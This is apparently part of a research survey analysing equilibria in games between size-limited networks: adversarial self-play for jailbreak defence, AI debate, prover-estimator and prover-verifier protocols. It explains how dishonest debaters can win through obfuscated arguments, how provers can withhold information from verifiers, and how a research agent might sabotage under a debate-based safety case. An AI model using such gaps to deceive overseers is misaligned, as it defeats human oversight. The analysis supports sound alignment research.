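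With the payoff *xy*, for example, two separate players circle around the equilibrium at (0, 0). If a single weight *θ* serves as both *x* and *y*, the minimiser's step of −*ηθ* and the maximiser's step of +*ηθ* cancel, so training leaves *θ* at its starting value. If *θ* starts at 3, the payoff stays at 9, although the minimiser could lower it to 0 by choosing *x* = 0. Similarly, the average update of the attack-and-defence network in the table is zero however the network divides its capacity, so random noise in training determines the division.

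Unlike equilibria, resting points also depend on the details of the algorithm. *SPIRAL* subtracts each role's average reward before computing the update. This reduces noise but hardly changes the average update, so the resting points stay almost the same. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of each role's rewards. In a zero-sum game the two roles have the same spread of rewards, but their attacker earns an extra reward for keeping the intent of the request it rewrites. The division can therefore give one role more weight than the other. In the attack-and-defence example, even slightly more weight for the attacker would move all the capacity into attack.

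*SPIRAL* includes a training run that settled on a bad result. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the separate averages for the two roles, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and some of its replies were only the word "bet". Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent, and after step 200 the gradients were close to zero.

A player who always bets is easy to exploit in Kuhn poker, the simplified poker used in the training. The deck has three cards. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and a bet adds one more chip. If the first player bets with every card, the second can fold the lowest card and call with the other two, winning 1/3 of a chip per hand on average. In equilibrium, the second player wins only 1/18.

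An even score in self-play is also weak evidence of equilibrium. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their model against its own copy from 16 steps earlier, and the newer version won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16, 51.7 per cent at step 128 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. Steady progress, a standstill or a slow cycle could each produce these scores. Games against an outside opponent are more informative. The model trained on all three games won 59.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over those games and three new ones, up from 18.7 per cent before training. The model clearly improved, but these results don't measure how much an opponent trained specifically to beat it would gain. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't claim an equilibrium in describing their method.

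### Two networks from one checkpoint

*DUEL* claims an equilibrium, but its players do not share their trained weights. The Challenger writes a true claim about an image and then a false one that differs from it as little as possible, and the Solver judges whether each is true. Both players start as the same pretrained model, and training changes only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) that each player has to itself. One player can therefore improve while the other stays fixed, and learning one role uses none of the other's adapter capacity.

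The proof applies Glicksberg's theorem to mixtures over weights, but then writes the result for single networks:

$$\max_\theta \min_\phi V(\theta,\phi) \;=\; \min_\phi \max_\theta V(\theta,\phi),$$

where *V* is the payoff, *θ* the Solver's weights and *φ* the Challenger's. This would mean that the minimax gap between single networks is zero, which does not follow. The number-choosing game with payoff (*x* − *y*)² meets all of the theorem's conditions and has a gap of 1/4.

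The slip may come from the paper's notation, which describes mixed strategies as distributions over outputs. A single language model produces a distribution over outputs, but a mixed strategy in Glicksberg's theorem is a distribution over whole networks. The two are not interchangeable here. The Solver's reward depends on the probability it gave its own answer, so the payoff is not linear in its output distribution. The distributions that a network of fixed size can produce also need not form a convex set.

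The paper also shows that, at an equilibrium, the Solver must be equally accurate on true and false claims if the Challenger can adjust their difficulty independently. Otherwise, the Challenger could gain by making the easier kind harder. In long training runs, the Solver moved far from equal accuracy by answering "no" more and more often, which is right for false claims and wrong for true ones. Its reward on true claims fell to zero after about 3,000 steps, and the signal that could have corrected the bias disappeared.

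*DUEL* stabilised the rewards for all 5,000 steps by guaranteeing a minimum reward for correct answers. That guarantee changes the payoffs, so the stability is not evidence that the original game had an equilibrium between two single networks. The main experiments omitted the minimum and still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 64.6 to 66.0 per cent, so useful training evidently doesn't require an equilibrium.

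### A safety theorem for attackers and defenders

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender are in equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe, as judged by a reward model (Theorem 1). The reward model scores each reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it.

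The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender in an equilibrium gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sends this prompt brings the score down to −1, so the equilibrium score can't be higher than that. But a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0, so the defender could gain by switching to refusal, which means the pair was not an equilibrium.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues state in an appendix that the theorem does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. It doesn't show that one exists either, but existence is easy to show in this idealised game if there is at least one prompt to which no reply scores higher than a refusal. One equilibrium is then a network that always sends that prompt as attacker and refuses everything as defender. No other attacker can push the score below 0 against constant refusals, and no other defender can raise it above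 0 on that prompt. A single small network can play both roles, so it meets the theorem's condition with shared weights, but refusing everything makes it useless as well as perfectly safe.

The actual training is designed to prevent this outcome. Half of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. The attacker can only rewrite requests from a fixed collection, and half of the requests reach the defender unchanged. The appendix treats some of these rules as constraints, requiring that attackers remain capable of producing harmless prompts and that defenders not refuse harmless requests. It then asserts that Theorem 1 applies "verbatim".

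The proof doesn't carry over, because these constraints rule out both strategies it depends on. The defender can no longer refuse everything, and the attacker can no longer send the same dangerous prompt every time. Suppose half of the prompts must be harmless, and a good answer to a harmless prompt scores 1. A defender that answers everything, including the harmful requests, then averages (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as constant refusal would earn, so the contradiction disappears.

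A defender that refuses the harmful requests and answers the others would average 1/2. If a network of the permitted size can do this, the defender that answers everything is not in equilibrium. A theorem for the constrained game must therefore assume that one network of the permitted size can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones however the attacker words them. With shared weights, that network must also have the capacity to play the attacker.

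In training, the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless nearly 100 per cent of the time, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that training had reached the region of safe defenders that the theory predicts. But PAIR, an outside attack that repeatedly refines a prompt, still succeeded against their largest model (14 billion parameters) 10.8 per cent of the time after self-play, down from 21.8 per cent before. An equilibrium defender in the idealised game would give no unsafe replies, so this defender was not at equilibrium unless the separate judge that scored these attacks was stricter than the reward model. The training schedule doesn't test for equilibrium either, because it stops after 200 steps, when the learning rate has fallen by about two-thirds, and a flat curve near the end may partly reflect smaller updates.

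Self-play still did better than training on a fixed set of prompts. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 74.2 per cent of the time. Training only the defender reduced this to 50.5 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 37.2 per cent. The attacks also became more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. Game theory predicts this, because a player never needs to randomise against an opponent that doesn't change.

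## What the theorems for debate and proof protocols assume about capacity

The safety theorem for attackers and defenders failed once the training rules excluded the strategies its proof relied on. A limit on network size can also exclude strategies that a debate theorem's proof relies on, so we need to know which strategies each proof uses and how much computation they take.

Five protocols have formal guarantees. The oldest is the debate game of Irving and colleagues. Its successor, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is designed so that an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces one debater with an estimator, which assigns probabilities to the remaining debater's claims. The last two protocols also train the verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable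 Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a single message from prover to verifier, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows a longer exchange.

| Protocol | Honest side | Dishonest side | Judge | Permitted strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | unlimited | unlimited | polynomial time | any function |
| Doubly-efficient debate | polynomial time | unlimited | a limited number of human judgements | any algorithm |
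| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | one member of a chosen set | unlimited | one human judgement | any finite set, such as networks of one size |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | more than the prover | one member of the same set | one human judgement | circuits that can run the prover |
| Prover-verifier game | a prover from a chosen set | a prover from the same set | a verifier from a chosen set | weights in training, sets of functions in the proofs |
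| Neural interactive proof | a prover from a chosen set | a prover from the same set | a verifier from a chosen set | settings of finitely many parameters |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

### Debaters with unlimited computation

Irving and colleagues' theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It shows that each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the correct answer. An equilibrium exists because the debate is finite and the players take turns, so the optimal strategies can be found by backward induction.

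One example is counting the primes below 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. They repeat this within the half he chose until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For *n* = 100, the judge needs about a hundred subtractions and one primality test.

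Bob's task is much harder, because he has to know the correct counts to see which half is wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, about 10¹⁵ for *n* = 100. For *n* = 1,000, the judge's part of the debate is only about ten times longer, but Bob needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, so no network could play his strategy. Irving and colleagues present such results as analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

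If Bob's computation is limited, lying can become easier than refuting a lie. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that this number is not prime but doesn't find a factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. To expose the lie, the opponent has to choose a range that does contain one, then the right part of that range, and so on. This amounts to factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

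Both debaters know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges each time, an opponent who guesses has a one in ten billion chance of choosing the right range in all ten rounds. The liar needs hardly any computation. The game can still have an equilibrium, but a dishonest one, as in the small debate where the critic could only play D1. Here, a larger critic of any practical size wouldn't help.

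### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the debater to write out its full argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater carries out the reasoning once, and an honest opponent repeats it and looks for the first difference. For an argument with a million steps, each needs on the order of 20 million operations. A dishonest player gains nothing from unlimited computation, because a correct argument contains no wrong step to name and an honest opponent can always find the mistake in an incorrect one.

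The theorem is about what honest players can guarantee rather than equilibria, but it directly implies an equilibrium when the judge is deterministic. Honest debaters win every debate in which they are right, so when two networks both play honestly, neither can gain by changing its strategy. This remains an equilibrium under any size limit that allows both honest strategies.

Human judgements vary, however, so a second version of the theorem treats each one as random. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5. Some other strategy might win more often against a particular opponent, so this guarantee doesn't identify an equilibrium. The theorem also requires that if the probabilities of all judgements change by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *Kδ*.

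The protocol is efficient in the sense that the amount of human judgement grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. The constants are large, though. With *K* = 1, the judge in the published proof collects about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step, and for an argument of 1,000 steps, an honest debater simulates about 50 million judgements per step. These figures are sufficient for the proof, but a real debate would probably need far fewer judgements. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

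The theorem leaves two kinds of work out of the honest debater's computation. One is predicting human judgement. The theorem lets debaters consult that judgement directly, whereas a trained network has to predict it from what it has learned. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that this may overstate the debaters' ability. The other is finding a solution. When a debater has to propose its own plan or proof, the theorem assumes the honest debater is given a correct one and counts only the work of defending it, but a network large enough to defend a proof may be too small to find it.

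### Assigning probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, nobody has to locate the mistake. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to them. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller subclaims. She earns a reward if Bob's next set of probabilities contradicts his previous estimate in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a person judges a claim directly.

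Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither player can tell which it is. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each subclaim a 90 per cent probability of being true, and the main claim, which needs all ten, a probability of zero. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

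Unfortunately, Bob can use the same method against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on each subclaim. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be *ρ*-stable. If errors change the answer to each subclaim with probability at most *δ*, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \;\le\; \rho\,\delta.$$

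A conclusion that holds only if five subclaims are all true has *ρ* = 5. If instead a majority of five studies decides the conclusion and four support it, at least two of the four would have to be wrong to change the result, so *ρ* = 2. An estimator who denies a true conclusion must then be off by at least 1/2 on one of the studies, and an honest prover can pick that study. The condition limits how far Bob can spread out his errors.

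The definition uses the overall probability of an error in each subclaim. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this mistake.

An honest prover needs stability to win, but an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without it. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable may therefore lose, in which case the protocol rejects a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be unstable, and that debaters could instead support them with machine-checked proofs.

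Stability also determines how much computation an honest estimator needs. In a debate of depth *d*, an honest prover with a stable argument expects a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>. An honest estimator can hold any prover to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \;+\; \eta$$

with a circuit of size at most proportional to *q*2<sup>3*q*</sup>*nd*²/*η*², where *q* is the number of subclaims per round and *n* the length of the question in bits. Each component of the circuit may run the prover. For dishonesty to be unprofitable, the error *η* has to be small compared with 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>. A less stable argument therefore requires a more accurate, and so larger, estimator.

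### What the estimator theorem demands of networks

The resulting theorem on equilibria covers a game where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator replies. In every approximate equilibrium of this game, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly. Such an equilibrium always exists because the strategy sets are finite. The theorem doesn't establish that an equilibrium exists when the players choose simultaneously.

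With *ε* = 0.02, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 90 per cent of questions. The table gives its requirements for a debate of depth three with five subclaims per round and questions of 1,000 bits, if we set the unspecified constant in the circuit size to 1:

| | Majority of five, four in favour (*ρ* = 2) | All five needed (*ρ* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prover's expected payoff | 0.0625 | 0.0016 |
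| Questions on which one prover must get every subclaim right | 99.875% | 99.9968% |
| Largest gain from deviating | 0.00125 | 0.000032 |
| Size of the estimator's circuit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The condition in the second row demands a lot of capacity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the provers to be language models of a given architecture and size, but they require a single model to answer every subclaim that can come up. With five subclaims per round and three rounds of splitting, each question has 155 subclaims. If errors were independent, a prover could get at most about one subclaim in 124,000 wrong and still meet the condition. A prover with 99 per cent accuracy would get all 155 right on only 21 per cent of questions.

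In the next step of the proof, the prover checks the estimator's probability for every subclaim and chooses the least accurate one. A network that can answer subclaims one at a time doesn't necessarily have enough capacity to do this as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for any set of provers, but their proof doesn't show that the combined strategy belongs to the original set. If provers are limited to a fixed number of weights, we have to assume this.

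The estimator needs more capacity than the prover because its circuit can run the prover many times, so the theorem doesn't cover a prover and an estimator of equal size, such as two copies of one model. The circuit size is an upper bound, and a much smaller estimator may be enough in practice. The bound doesn't depend on how many strategies the prover can choose from, unlike the earlier bounds on mixtures of networks.

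Even where a suitable estimator exists, the proof does not give a practical way to train one. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent, correcting its probabilities whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain.

### When the verifier also learns

In the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, the prover always argues for the answer "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". They assume that at least one permitted verifier is perfectly reliable, meaning that some permitted prover can convince it whenever the correct answer is "yes", and no permitted prover can convince it when the correct answer is "no".

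Under this assumption, the reliable verifier and a prover that convinces it whenever the correct answer is "yes" form an equilibrium. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve, and the prover can't persuade it of anything more. The theorem therefore establishes that an equilibrium exists if this verifier and prover fit within the size limits. It doesn't show that every equilibrium is reliable, since a verifier that ignores the prover can also be in equilibrium. If the verifier commits to its strategy first, all equilibria are reliable.

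The verifier must also choose its weights before it sees the question. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play and find that a verifier that sees the question first can pick weights that always produce the right answer to it, so it does not need the prover. A trained model's weights, by contrast, have to work for every question that comes later.

Hammond and Adam-Day show that Anil and colleagues' result depends on assuming a verifier that is deterministic and never wrong. If a valid protocol needs a verifier that randomises, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first may not be a valid protocol, and a valid protocol may not be such an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol allows several rounds of messages. Under it, if a problem has a valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first.

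A proof system is valid if the verifier rarely rejects a true claim when the prover is honest and rarely accepts a false one whatever the prover does. Whether one exists depends on which provers and verifiers the game permits. If provers have unlimited computing power and verifiers run in randomised polynomial time, every problem in PSPACE has one. Hammond and Adam-Day define strategies by finitely many parameters but don't prove a comparable result for networks of a given size, so the existence of a valid system is again an assumption about capacity.

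Their theorem also measures the verifier by its error on its worst question. Suppose a verifier answers a million questions and is right on all but one, a false claim that a prover can always get it to accept. Its average error is one in a million, but the proof system isn't valid. Networks are usually trained to minimise average error, which Hammond and Adam-Day show keeps worst-case error low only under extra conditions. They warn that the strength of results on interactive proofs doesn't carry over to machine-learning systems and that their methods don't guarantee safety.

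### One network for every question

All these guarantees still hold under a size limit if one network within the limit can play the honest strategy on every question it may face, because the limit then removes only rival strategies. This condition is stronger than having an efficient algorithm for each question. Any single question with a short rebuttal has a trivially efficient algorithm that prints the rebuttal, but one network must have enough capacity to produce the rebuttals for all the questions.

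For example, suppose each rebuttal consists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the rebuttals have nothing in common. Each then takes about 332 bits to store, so a network with a billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 48 million of them. In a debate on 100 million such questions, each question has an efficient honest reply, but no network of that size can give them all.

A network needs far less capacity for a general method than for a list of separate answers. If it can multiply, for example, it doesn't have to store every product. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest strategy for a whole class of questions can be a single procedure: follow the given instructions and write down each step. The paper defines a separate game for each question, but its honest debaters can use the same program when the instructions stay the same. The main demand on capacity comes from knowledge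 of human judgement and, where necessary, the solution itself, both of which the theorem supplies to the debaters. It is unknown how much of an honest debate about law or medicine a network could reduce to general methods.

If the honest strategy doesn't fit in a network of the allowed size, the theorems no longer determine the outcome. As in the small debate games, the limited game may have an honest equilibrium, a dishonest one or none.

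### Whether approximate honesty is enough

It may be unreasonable to demand that a network play the honest strategy perfectly, but imperfect networks can still form an approximate pure equilibrium. Suppose the debater's average winning rate is *V* when unlimited players both play optimally. A network that plays the debater's optimal strategy on 95 per cent of the questions and loses all the others still guarantees at least *V* − 0.05. If another network can play the opponent's optimal strategy on 95 per cent of the questions, it limits every debater to *V* + 0.05. The two networks then form a 0.1-equilibrium.

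However, other 0.1-equilibria of the same game may be much less honest. In the debate with two deceptive arguments, lying lowers the debater's probability of winning by 0.5 against D12, the critic that can expose both. A debater that lies on a fifth of the questions loses only 0.1 on average, so this debater and D12 still form a 0.1-equilibrium. If the critic can only mix D1 and D2 evenly, lying lowers the debater's probability of winning by 0.1. The debater could then lie on every question, choosing randomly between O1 and O2, and neither player could gain more than 0.1 by changing strategy.

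The allowable *ε* therefore depends on how much more reward a player gets for honesty than for lying. In the prover-estimator example with *ρ* = 2, a correct answer is worth only 0.0625, so the theorem allows a gain from deviating of at most 0.00125. Measuring a gain that small would take many debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think an average-case analysis is necessary here, and their theorem guarantees correct answers only on most questions. That may be enough if mistakes do little harm or a later check catches them. But a model that is right on 90 per cent of questions could be wrong on the ones that matter, so the guarantee isn't enough when a single wrong answer can do great damage.

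Another way to get around the size limit is to let the network compute for longer. A language model can write down intermediate results and read them again, so its weights need to contain a method but not every result. The single threshold unit from the earlier debate shows how much this can help. It could not choose the right reply to each of four deceptive arguments, which called for reply A if exactly one of two features was present and reply B otherwise.

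When the unit runs twice, it also takes as input a note holding the result of the first pass (initially 0) and the pass number (0, then 1). It adds up the features, subtracts twice the note, adds the pass number, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5.

| Features present | First total | Note | Second total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| one | 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |

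The unit now exposes all four arguments with the same weights in both passes, and the game has a pure honest equilibrium. Similarly, the prover-estimator theorem doesn't require the estimator's whole circuit to fit into one set of weights. Software could run a smaller model many times, although 9 × 10¹⁴ components would still be far too many.

Longer computation can't supply facts that are neither in the weights nor in the context. It also gives a dishonest opponent more time to construct an argument. In the factoring example, no practical amount of time lets the honest side catch up.

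A debater that can't work out the answer could also admit it, and Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward this if the debater can show that the admission is justified. This would give a small network an honest strategy for questions beyond its capacity. But if admitting ignorance wins too easily, the debates become useless. Obfuscated arguments create the opposite failure, which is harder to notice. A debater may claim to know something that it doesn't, and its opponent can't prove its ignorance.

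### From an equilibrium to a trained model

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The sketch treats the step from equilibrium to trained model as a separate claim, that training has made the agent good at the debate game. A second claim is that an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest. The theorems on debate support only the second claim. For the first, the sketch relies on guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviour.

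A size limit affects both claims. If the honest strategy doesn't fit in the agent's weights, no amount of exploration will find it, and the best strategy that does fit may be dishonest. A safety case for a particular model would therefore need evidence that a network of that size can play honestly on the questions it will face.

The sketch includes a claim that the agent's setting can tolerate some errors, so the agent need not be perfectly honest. It also proposes continued training during deployment to keep the agent honest. This training changes the weights, so any evidence about an equilibrium would need regular updating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that alignment safety cases in general pay too little attention to managing risks throughout a system's life.

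Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, and the training produced degenerate strategies instead of honest ones.

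## Weaker solution concepts that bounded networks can satisfy

Games between networks of limited size may have no pure equilibrium, so researchers have proposed weaker conditions. Some let the opponent respond when a player changes its weights. Others require only that a player can't gain from small changes, or from changes that its own search can find.

### Committing first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, plays a best response to it. The leader chooses the strategy that serves it best once the follower has responded. In a zero-sum game with the maximiser as leader, this means choosing the *w* that maximises

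$$m(w) \;=\; \min_\theta F(w,\theta).$$

A best commitment exists whenever both players' weights are capped and the payoff is continuous. A small change in *w* then changes the payoff only slightly against every *θ* at once, so *m* is also continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. The payoff need not be concave or convex. In the circle game, for example, a generator that commits first can limit the discriminator to 1/3, even though no pair of single networks is in equilibrium.

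The leader's guarantee holds against every permitted opponent, but it may be weak. In the debate with two deceptive arguments, a critic that commits to the single network D1 concedes 0.9 to a lying debater. If the critic instead commits to an even mixture of D1 and D2, it concedes only 0.6, to an honest debater.

With the debater as leader, as in the prover-estimator theorem, the outcome is honest even if both players use single networks, because the critic can answer O1 with D1 and O2 with D2. This holds only while the critic can still adapt. If its weights stay fixed at D1 while the debater continues to train, the debater does better by switching to O2.

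In games that are not zero-sum, a further complication is that the leader may have only an approximately best commitment. This can happen when the follower is indifferent between two replies and ties go against the leader, as in the definition that Hammond and Adam-Day use. Suppose a verifier, as leader, commits to checking a share *x* of a prover's answers. The verifier receives 1 if the prover is honest and 0 if it cheats, minus *x* for checking. The prover receives 0 if it is honest. If it cheats, it receives 1 when the verifier doesn't check and −1 when it does, which averages 1 − 2*x*. The verifier would like to check exactly half the answers, but the prover is then indifferent and may cheat. Checking 51 per cent earns the verifier 0.49, and checking even closer to half can bring its payoff as close to 0.5 as it likes without reaching 0.5.

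### Whether the prover or the verifier should commit first

In a prover-verifier game, the order of moves can determine whether the verifier learns anything from the prover. Anil and colleagues consider every order in which the two players can choose their weights and see the question. They assume throughout that some permitted verifier is perfectly reliable.

| Order of moves | Is every reliable pair an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium reliable? | What can go wrong |
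|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose weights at once, then see the question | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | no | the prover withholds information |
| The four orders in which the verifier sees the question before choosing | no | no | the verifier outputs a fixed answer |

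When the verifier commits first, it chooses a reliable strategy, because only a reliable strategy avoids mistakes after the prover's best reply. If the permitted set contains no reliable verifier, a best or nearly best commitment can still exist, but the overseer then gets only the least bad verifier of that size.

When the prover commits first, it does better by sending the verifier no information. In the example in Anil and colleagues' proof, half the questions have the answer "yes", and each player's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to the answer that player wants. The prover always wants "yes". If its messages reveal the answer, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0 on half the questions, and the prover's loss is infinite. If it always sends the same message, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's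 loss is log 2, about 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the practice of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

The result depends on the logarithm, which penalises a probability near 0 much more than it rewards one near 1. If the prover's reward were the average probability of "yes", both strategies would earn 1/2.

Gradient training can lead to either outcome. Suppose the prover can send a valid proof only when the answer is "yes", but can always send a blank message. Once the verifier has adapted, the results are:

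| Proofs sent when the answer is "yes" | Verifier's probability of "yes" after a blank | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.32 |

A prover that anticipates the verifier's reaction will send no proofs, because each proof makes its blanks more suspicious, but a prover that treats the verifier as fixed will send more proofs. At 50 per cent, for instance, its loss is 1.10 for a blank and zero for a proof. Anil and colleagues prove both results for gradient descent in a slightly richer version of this game. In their proof of the good outcome, the verifier learns much faster than the prover and so keeps adapting to it. Training still succeeds because the prover's gradient ignores that adaptation.

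Restricting the provers to small networks does not make it easier to build a reliable verifier. A verifier is reliable only if no permitted prover can fool it, and Anil and colleagues permit every network that sends one fixed message whatever the question. A reliable verifier must therefore reject every possible message on every question whose answer is "no". Limiting a prover's size can reduce how many questions it exploits, but a prover needs to store only one misleading message to make the verifier unreliable.

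Training a verifier as leader is difficult. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method in which the prover learns much faster than the verifier, and each verifier update includes a correction for how the prover will respond. The exact correction uses the matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss. For a prover with a billion weights, this matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, so it has to be approximated in practice. Even the exact method converges only locally, near a commitment that no small change improves. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use it to train the language models in their own experiments.

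Anil and colleagues train both players as if they moved simultaneously, then check whether the verifier withstands a stronger prover. This makes sense in their game because every equilibrium with the verifier as leader is also an ordinary equilibrium. It would not work in the two-critic debate when each side plays a single network, because each side then has a best commitment but there is no ordinary equilibrium.

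### Letting the opponent respond at a price

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose proximal equilibrium as a compromise between Stackelberg and ordinary equilibrium. If the generator changes its strategy, the discriminator may respond, but it pays a penalty for moving away from its current strategy *D*. The payoff becomes

$$F_\lambda(D,G) \;=\; \max_{\tilde D}\Big[F(\tilde D,G) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \tilde D - D\rVert^2\Big],$$

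and a pair is a *λ*-proximal equilibrium if it is an ordinary equilibrium under this payoff. With *λ* = 0 the discriminator can respond freely, so the solutions are the Stackelberg equilibria with the generator as leader. As *λ* grows the discriminator can respond less and less, and in the limit only ordinary equilibria remain. A pair that qualifies for one value of *λ* also qualifies for every smaller value.

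In the two-critic debate, the debater takes the generator's place. The honest strategy H and critic D1 can form a proximal equilibrium. Suppose retraining the critic from D1 to D2 carries a penalty of *c*. A debater that switches from H to O2 then gets the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 + *c*, so honesty is its best choice if *c* is at most 0.5. An overseer could rely on this only if the critic retrains whenever the debater changes strategy.

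For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by the average squared difference between their slopes on real data. They prove that in the second-order Wasserstein GAN, the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium if the optimal discriminators for all the generators together form a convex set. With the cost ½(*x* − *x*′)², the theorem guarantees this for *λ* up to 1.

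The quadratic version of the bell-curve game meets this condition, although it has no ordinary equilibrium. For *σ* = 2, a generator that shifts its samples by *u* lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/2 − *u*²/2 if the discriminator stays fixed at *x*²/4. If the discriminator can respond by adding a linear term, the penalised payoff is

$$\frac12 \;+\; \frac{2-\lambda}{2(2+\lambda)}\,u^2.$$

For *λ* = 1 this is 1/2 + *u*²/6, so shifting makes the generator worse off. The pair is a proximal equilibrium for every *λ* up to 2. Above 2, the penalty restricts the discriminator so much that the generator benefits from a small shift.

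The theorem for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN has a similar convexity condition. It also requires that the most efficient way to turn the real distribution into the generated one moves every real point by at least *λ*/2. In the first bell-curve game, the generated distribution is half as wide as the real one, so the most efficient way is to halve every value. This hardly moves points near zero, so the theorem covers this game only when *λ* = 0.

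A calculation from the definitions shows that the game has no proximal equilibrium for any positive *λ*. The only candidate for the discriminator is |*x*|, up to a constant. Against it, a small shift *u* by the generator lowers the payoff by about 0.40*u*². The discriminator can gain only by changing its slope between 0 and 2*u*, which recovers at most about 0.27*u*³/*λ*. With *λ* = 1 and *u* = 0.1, the generator gains 0.0040 from the shift and the discriminator recovers only 0.0003. The generator can always gain from a small enough shift, so proximal equilibria are not guaranteed to exist either.

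### Ruling out only small changes

A pair of networks is a local equilibrium if neither player can gain by slightly changing its own weights. The concept fits gradient training, which changes the weights in small steps. Oliehoek and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, apart from special cases, convergence to a local equilibrium was the most that GAN training methods could guarantee.

Local equilibria can also fail to exist, as in the quadratic bell-curve game and the circle game. In the circle game, the generator gains by moving its point slightly towards the centre of the discriminator's bump until it gets there, and then the discriminator gains by moving the bump away.

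Oliehoek and colleagues point out that even when a local equilibrium exists, it can be arbitrarily far from an ordinary one. In the circle game, for example, there is nearly a local equilibrium when the bump is centred at 0° and the generator's point is at 120°. The bump is practically flat at 120°, so a step of 0.1 radians (about 6°) gains the generator less than 10⁻¹⁷, while moving to 0° would gain it 1. Training would stall here because the gradients are almost zero, and an overseer who looked only at small changes would find nothing wrong.

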